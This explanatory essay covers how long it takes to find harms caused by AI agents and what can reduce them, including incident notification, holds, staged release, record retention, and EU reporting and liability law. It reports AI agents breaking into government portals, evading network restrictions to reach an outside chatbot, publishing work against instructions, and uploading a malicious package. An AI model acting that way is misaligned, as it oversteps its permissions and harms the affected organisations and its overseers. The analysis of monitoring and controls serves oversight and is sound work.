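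| Case | From event to discovery | From discovery to notification | From notification to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 54 | 30 | 13 |
| OpenAI, New South Wales bushfire data | At least 91 | 2 | 1 |
| Anthropic, earliest of three incidents | At least 85 | 3 | 3 |

For breaches by Google's Gemini models, at least three months passed between the events in May and their confirmation in September.

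In all three cases in the table, the harm was immediate, but discovery took the longest. The developers had the evidence in their records from the first day, but nobody recognised it until an incident elsewhere gave them a reason to look. The victims didn't raise the alarm either. Two of the organisations that Anthropic contacted hadn't noticed anything, and Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed the Medicare breach.

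These delays probably understate the problem because they come only from discovered cases. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's review goes back to November 2025. Any undiscovered intrusion from that month is already more than a year old.

### A month before the e-mail

OpenAI reported the Medicare breach 30 days after discovering it, and could have avoided most of that delay. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which is based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, OpenAI sent its notice to an address where the public can report security problems. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, rated the incident as low impact, and took the portal offline that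 evening.

By then, the portal had stayed open to the same kind of intrusion for 88 days after the agent got in, including 34 after OpenAI's security team recorded the incident. Notifying the agency immediately wouldn't have recovered the files, but if the agency had reacted as quickly as it eventually did, the portal would have gone offline about four weeks sooner, giving anyone else less time to exploit the weakness.

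A developer that delays notice to investigate fully before alarming anyone may still send an inaccurate one. In this case, OpenAI took an extra month, then said in its e-mail that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. The later statement relayed by IT-Online lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". The New South Wales notice came two days after discovery, which suggests that the company had changed its practice.

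A better reason to delay public disclosure is that announcing a weakness before anyone has fixed it invites other attackers. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* describes a reporting framework that OpenAI published on 16 September, which puts cases affecting outside organisations on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. That reason doesn't justify delaying a private warning to the organisation that has to fix the weakness.

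A quick alarm doesn't guarantee a quick response. On 20 September, an agent in training got around network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. Mediafax reports that OpenAI's monitoring caught this after about 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued until about two and a half hours had passed. OpenAI also found similar cases that its monitoring had rated less seriously than it should have. Some alerts had been misread because the agent hadn't obtained the information it was seeking, which seemed to show that it hadn't reached the outside service.

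### Six records from one closed post

Even prompt discovery may be too late if other people can copy what an agent has done. OpenAI's long-running model was working on a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Against instructions, it published its results on GitHub, describing a new way of lowering the learning rate, which controls how much the small model changes at each step. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but according to the company, six later record submissions, ranging from 3,030 steps down to 2,890, cite it. One came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company, Prime Intellect, was testing on the contest. Claude found the post, used the method and credited it.

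If the method had contained a dangerous flaw, OpenAI would have had to get other people to remove it from their work. OpenAI could at least have found many of those people, because contestants credit each other. Programmers who copy a few lines from a public post often don't credit it, which makes them harder to find.

Software can also spread without anyone choosing to copy it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that a malicious package Claude Mythos 5 uploaded during a security exercise was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it in that time. Removing the package prevented further downloads but didn't undo its effects on those systems.

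### Postponing the point of no return

One remedy is to delay when an action takes effect. Suppose an agent tries to delete the old access key that the weekly backup uses. If the company's software disables the key for ten days before deleting it, the Sunday backup will fail, and somebody can read the error on Monday and switch the key back on in a minute.

The hold works because the evidence appears while the action is still reversible. For a backup that runs once a quarter, the hold would have to last more than 90 days. Holding an e-mail for an hour helps only if somebody checks it during that hour, because the recipient can't react until it is sent. Holds also delay useful work, which could be dangerous if the e-mail is an urgent order for medicines. No hospital could hold a roster for the year it might take to see whether nurses resign.

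An overseer can forbid actions that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a file, or require a person to approve them. Approval prevents the harm if the person recognises it. But if 1,000 agents each attempt five such actions a day and each check takes two minutes, checking takes about 167 hours a day. The reviewers would probably start approving requests without reading them properly.

These limits also have to work when the agent tries to get around them. After the September incident, OpenAI put in blocking controls at two independent levels, each meant to be enough on its own. If each fails once in 100 attempts for unrelated reasons, both fail once in 10,000. The second control adds much less protection if it shares a weakness with the first.

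Limiting irreversible actions doesn't prevent harm that builds up from many reversible ones. A manager can overrule any single ranking of job applicants, but after five years of rankings she can't give the rejected applicants the careers they might have had.

### Releasing to fewer people first

Staged release means giving a system to a small group and expanding access if nothing goes wrong. Fewer people suffer a slow harm before it is discovered, though the harm doesn't appear any sooner. OpenAI's limited internal use of its long-running model was a staged release that allowed the company to pause access when problems appeared.

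The lender from earlier shows what a small first stage costs. At full scale, its AI system makes ten harmful loans a day, which default after 90 days, among 200 ordinary defaults a day. Suppose the lender knows the ordinary default rate exactly and gives the system only a share $s$ of the applications. After $n$ days of visible defaults, the system has caused $10sn$ extra ones, while chance typically moves the total by $\sqrt{200sn}$. The extra defaults reach three times that amount when

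$$10sn = 3\sqrt{200sn}, \quad \text{so} \quad n = \frac{18}{s}.$$

Adding the 90-day delay gives the following results.

| Share of applications handled by the system | Day of the alarm | Harmful loans by then |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 108 | 1,080 |
| 50% | 126 | 630 |
| 10% | 270 | 270 |
| 1% | 1,890 | 189 |

Starting with 10% of the applications prevents three-quarters of the harm, but the alarm comes more than five months later. Starting with 1% prevents only a little more, and the alarm takes over five years, by which time the lender will have replaced the model. The lender needs evidence from about 180 harmful loans to distinguish the fault from chance, however small the first stage is. It would need far fewer if someone could identify individual harmful loans.

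Staging does not protect the people in the first group, and it can miss harms that appear only when a system is widely used, such as higher rents across a city whose landlords all follow the same algorithm.

### Rolling back, keeping records and searching them again

Rollback, which means restoring an earlier version, shortens the response after someone reports a harm. The developer has to keep the old version working, and users lose whatever the new one did better. Mediafax reports that OpenAI won't return the model from the September incident to training and intends to start a new run when research resumes, so it gives up at least some of the work already done. Rollback can't undo the effects of advice that people have already followed, or remove copies of the model that they have downloaded.

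Records make late discovery possible. If OpenAI had deleted its records after 30 days, its August review could not have found the June intrusion. Records have to be kept for longer than the longest delay the overseer expects plus the time she needs to investigate. For nurses who resign after a year, that means keeping the rosters and the information behind them for well over a year. Long storage also creates a risk, because agents' records can contain passwords and customers' data that somebody might steal.

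Searching the records again can find harms that the original monitor missed, because investigators now know what to look for. TechCentral.ie's *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* reports that OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day to search 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes), with AI doing much of the reading. Ninety days at that rate would cost at least $45 million. At an illustrative price of $20 per terabyte a month, storing the same records costs $1 million a month, or about as much as two days of searching. A company that deletes records to save money therefore saves relatively little and can no longer search them.

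By early October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. Some of them may not have been broken into, because the company says it leans towards notifying even when it is unclear whether the information was meant to be public. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* quotes OpenAI as saying it is working back "month by month", so organisations affected in the earliest months may wait longest for a warning.

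Outsiders can sometimes find what a company's own search hasn't found. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the research lab Transluce used data on the open web to uncover further agent activity on government sites. Transluce could not clearly attribute some of it to OpenAI. A developer's private records might identify the source of such activity, but only if the developer's own agents were responsible and the developer kept the records.

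Storing and searching records doesn't repair a harm. If someone copied a secret file a year ago, discovering it now doesn't make the file secret again, though its owner can still change any passwords it contained.

### Collingridge's dilemma

All these remedies work better if somebody sets them up before knowing what will go wrong. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but people can't yet see why they should change it. By the time its harms are obvious, so many other things depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

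One of his examples is the car. In the early 1900s, a British Royal Commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. The commissioners could have restricted cars fairly easily, but they could not have foreseen the later traffic, pollution and dependence on driving. By the time people knew about these problems, towns had been built around the car, which made it harder to restrict.

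Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this problem. He advised people to assume that some of their decisions will prove wrong, to look for errors after deciding, and to choose options whose errors can be found quickly and corrected at little cost. He also favoured keeping other options open and avoiding systems that fail badly when one assumption is wrong.

Suppose a hospital can save $1 million a year by replacing all its roster planners with AI, or $800,000 by keeping two planners who draw up some rosters by hand. If the AI works well for ten years, keeping the planners costs the hospital $2 million in lost savings. But if the AI's rosters are driving nurses away, a hospital that kept its planners can go back to making all its rosters by hand within weeks, without first having to recruit and train new planners. Collingridge's advice implies that the hospital should treat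 the $200,000 a year as the price of being able to correct a mistake.

Keeping a manual alternative is harder for companies with competitors, because they may lose business to rivals that don't keep one, years before the alternative proves useful. The advice also works only if someone keeps looking for errors. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time in June, but it didn't know it had a reason to.

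### What caution costs

Caution also delays benefits, and people who would have benefited can be harmed by the delay. Suppose an AI tool would prevent 100 deaths a year if every hospital used it. Testing it in a tenth of the hospitals for two years means giving up 90 prevented deaths a year, or 180 in total. Suppose also that the tool may have a hidden fault which would take two years to discover and which, at full scale, would cause 1,000 more deaths a year than the tool prevents. The test would then avoid 900 deaths a year, or 1,800. If $p$ is the chance of such a fault, testing first saves lives on balance only if

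$$1{,}800\,p > 180\,(1-p), \quad \text{so} \quad p > 9\%.$$

If experts put the chance at 2%, the cautious choice would lead to more deaths on average. But the calculation assumes that hospitals can stop using the tool as soon as they discover the fault. If they depend on it and need five more years to remove it, the test prevents 6,300 deaths and is worthwhile if the chance exceeds about 3%. It is therefore reasonable to release a useful system sooner when it is easy to correct.

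The objection is strongest against staged release and long approval procedures, which keep people waiting. It has little force against storing records or promptly telling an organisation that an agent has broken into its systems.

### When European law requires a report

Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches, and Information Age says the incident has strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027. The European Union already has a reporting rule, though most of it doesn't yet apply.

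Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act (2024) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four outcomes. These are death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The word "indirectly" matters for long-horizon harms because the definition still covers an incident in which a doctor chooses the wrong treatment after an AI tool misreads a scan.

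Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to report serious incidents to national authorities. They must report as soon as they establish that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The table gives the deadlines.

| Type of incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
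| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The reporting deadline runs from when the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident, so a provider that learns of a harm after two years can still report on time. The deadlines shorten the delay between discovery and notification, which was 30 days in the Medicare case, but not the much longer delay before discovery. The provider may send an incomplete report first. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect the investigation, which should help investigators who would otherwise find that the model has changed.

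An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses such as lending and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. So as of December 2026, the reporting duty in Article 73 has little practical effect.

Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. Even the reporting duty probably would not have covered the Medicare breach, which took place outside the EU, involved an unreleased model and caused no known serious injuries.

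### Liability for injuries that appear decades later

Compensation can help the victim of an injury and give companies a reason to prevent the next one. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024) covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes even careful manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defects. Each member state has to put it into national law.

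A claim normally expires ten years after the product goes on the market. If the victim couldn't sue within that time because the injury was latent, the limit is 25 years. Suppose a hospital buys a newly released AI tool in 2027, the tool misses a patient's slow-growing cancer, and she finds out in 2040. The ordinary limit passed in 2037, but she may be able to sue until 2052. She must also sue within three years of the day she knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and who was responsible.

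She still has to prove that the tool was defective, that she suffered an injury the law covers, and that the defect caused it. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the tool was defective. The court must also presume that the defect caused her injury if she has proved the defect and the injury is typical of it. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

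Many slow harms fall outside the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to private property and data. Borrowers who received loans they couldn't repay would have no claim under it for the financial loss alone, nor would job applicants for discrimination alone, though other laws may help them.

Harms that are visible only in statistics are especially hard to prove in court. Suppose the fall in Polish endoscopists' detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4% was entirely due to AI, and that 40 of every 100 patients had an adenoma. The doctors would have missed 11.6 adenomas per 100 patients before and 17.6 afterwards. The chance that AI was responsible for any particular miss is then

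$$\frac{17.6 - 11.6}{17.6} \approx 34\%.$$

A court that asks whether AI more probably than not caused a patient's injury would have to reject all these claims, even though a third were justified. The patients would also have to show that a tool that finds adenomas correctly is defective because doctors who have used it become less attentive when they work without it.

The manufacturer has a further defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the manufacturer controlled the product. Member states may exclude this defence. Where it applies, it could defeat claims over the harms that were hardest to foresee.

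A late claim also depends on old records. The AI Act will require companies to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Six months would have been long enough to find the Medicare breach. But if a patient sues 20 years after a scan, the company may have deleted the log after six months, and a court can't order it to disclose a log it no longer has.
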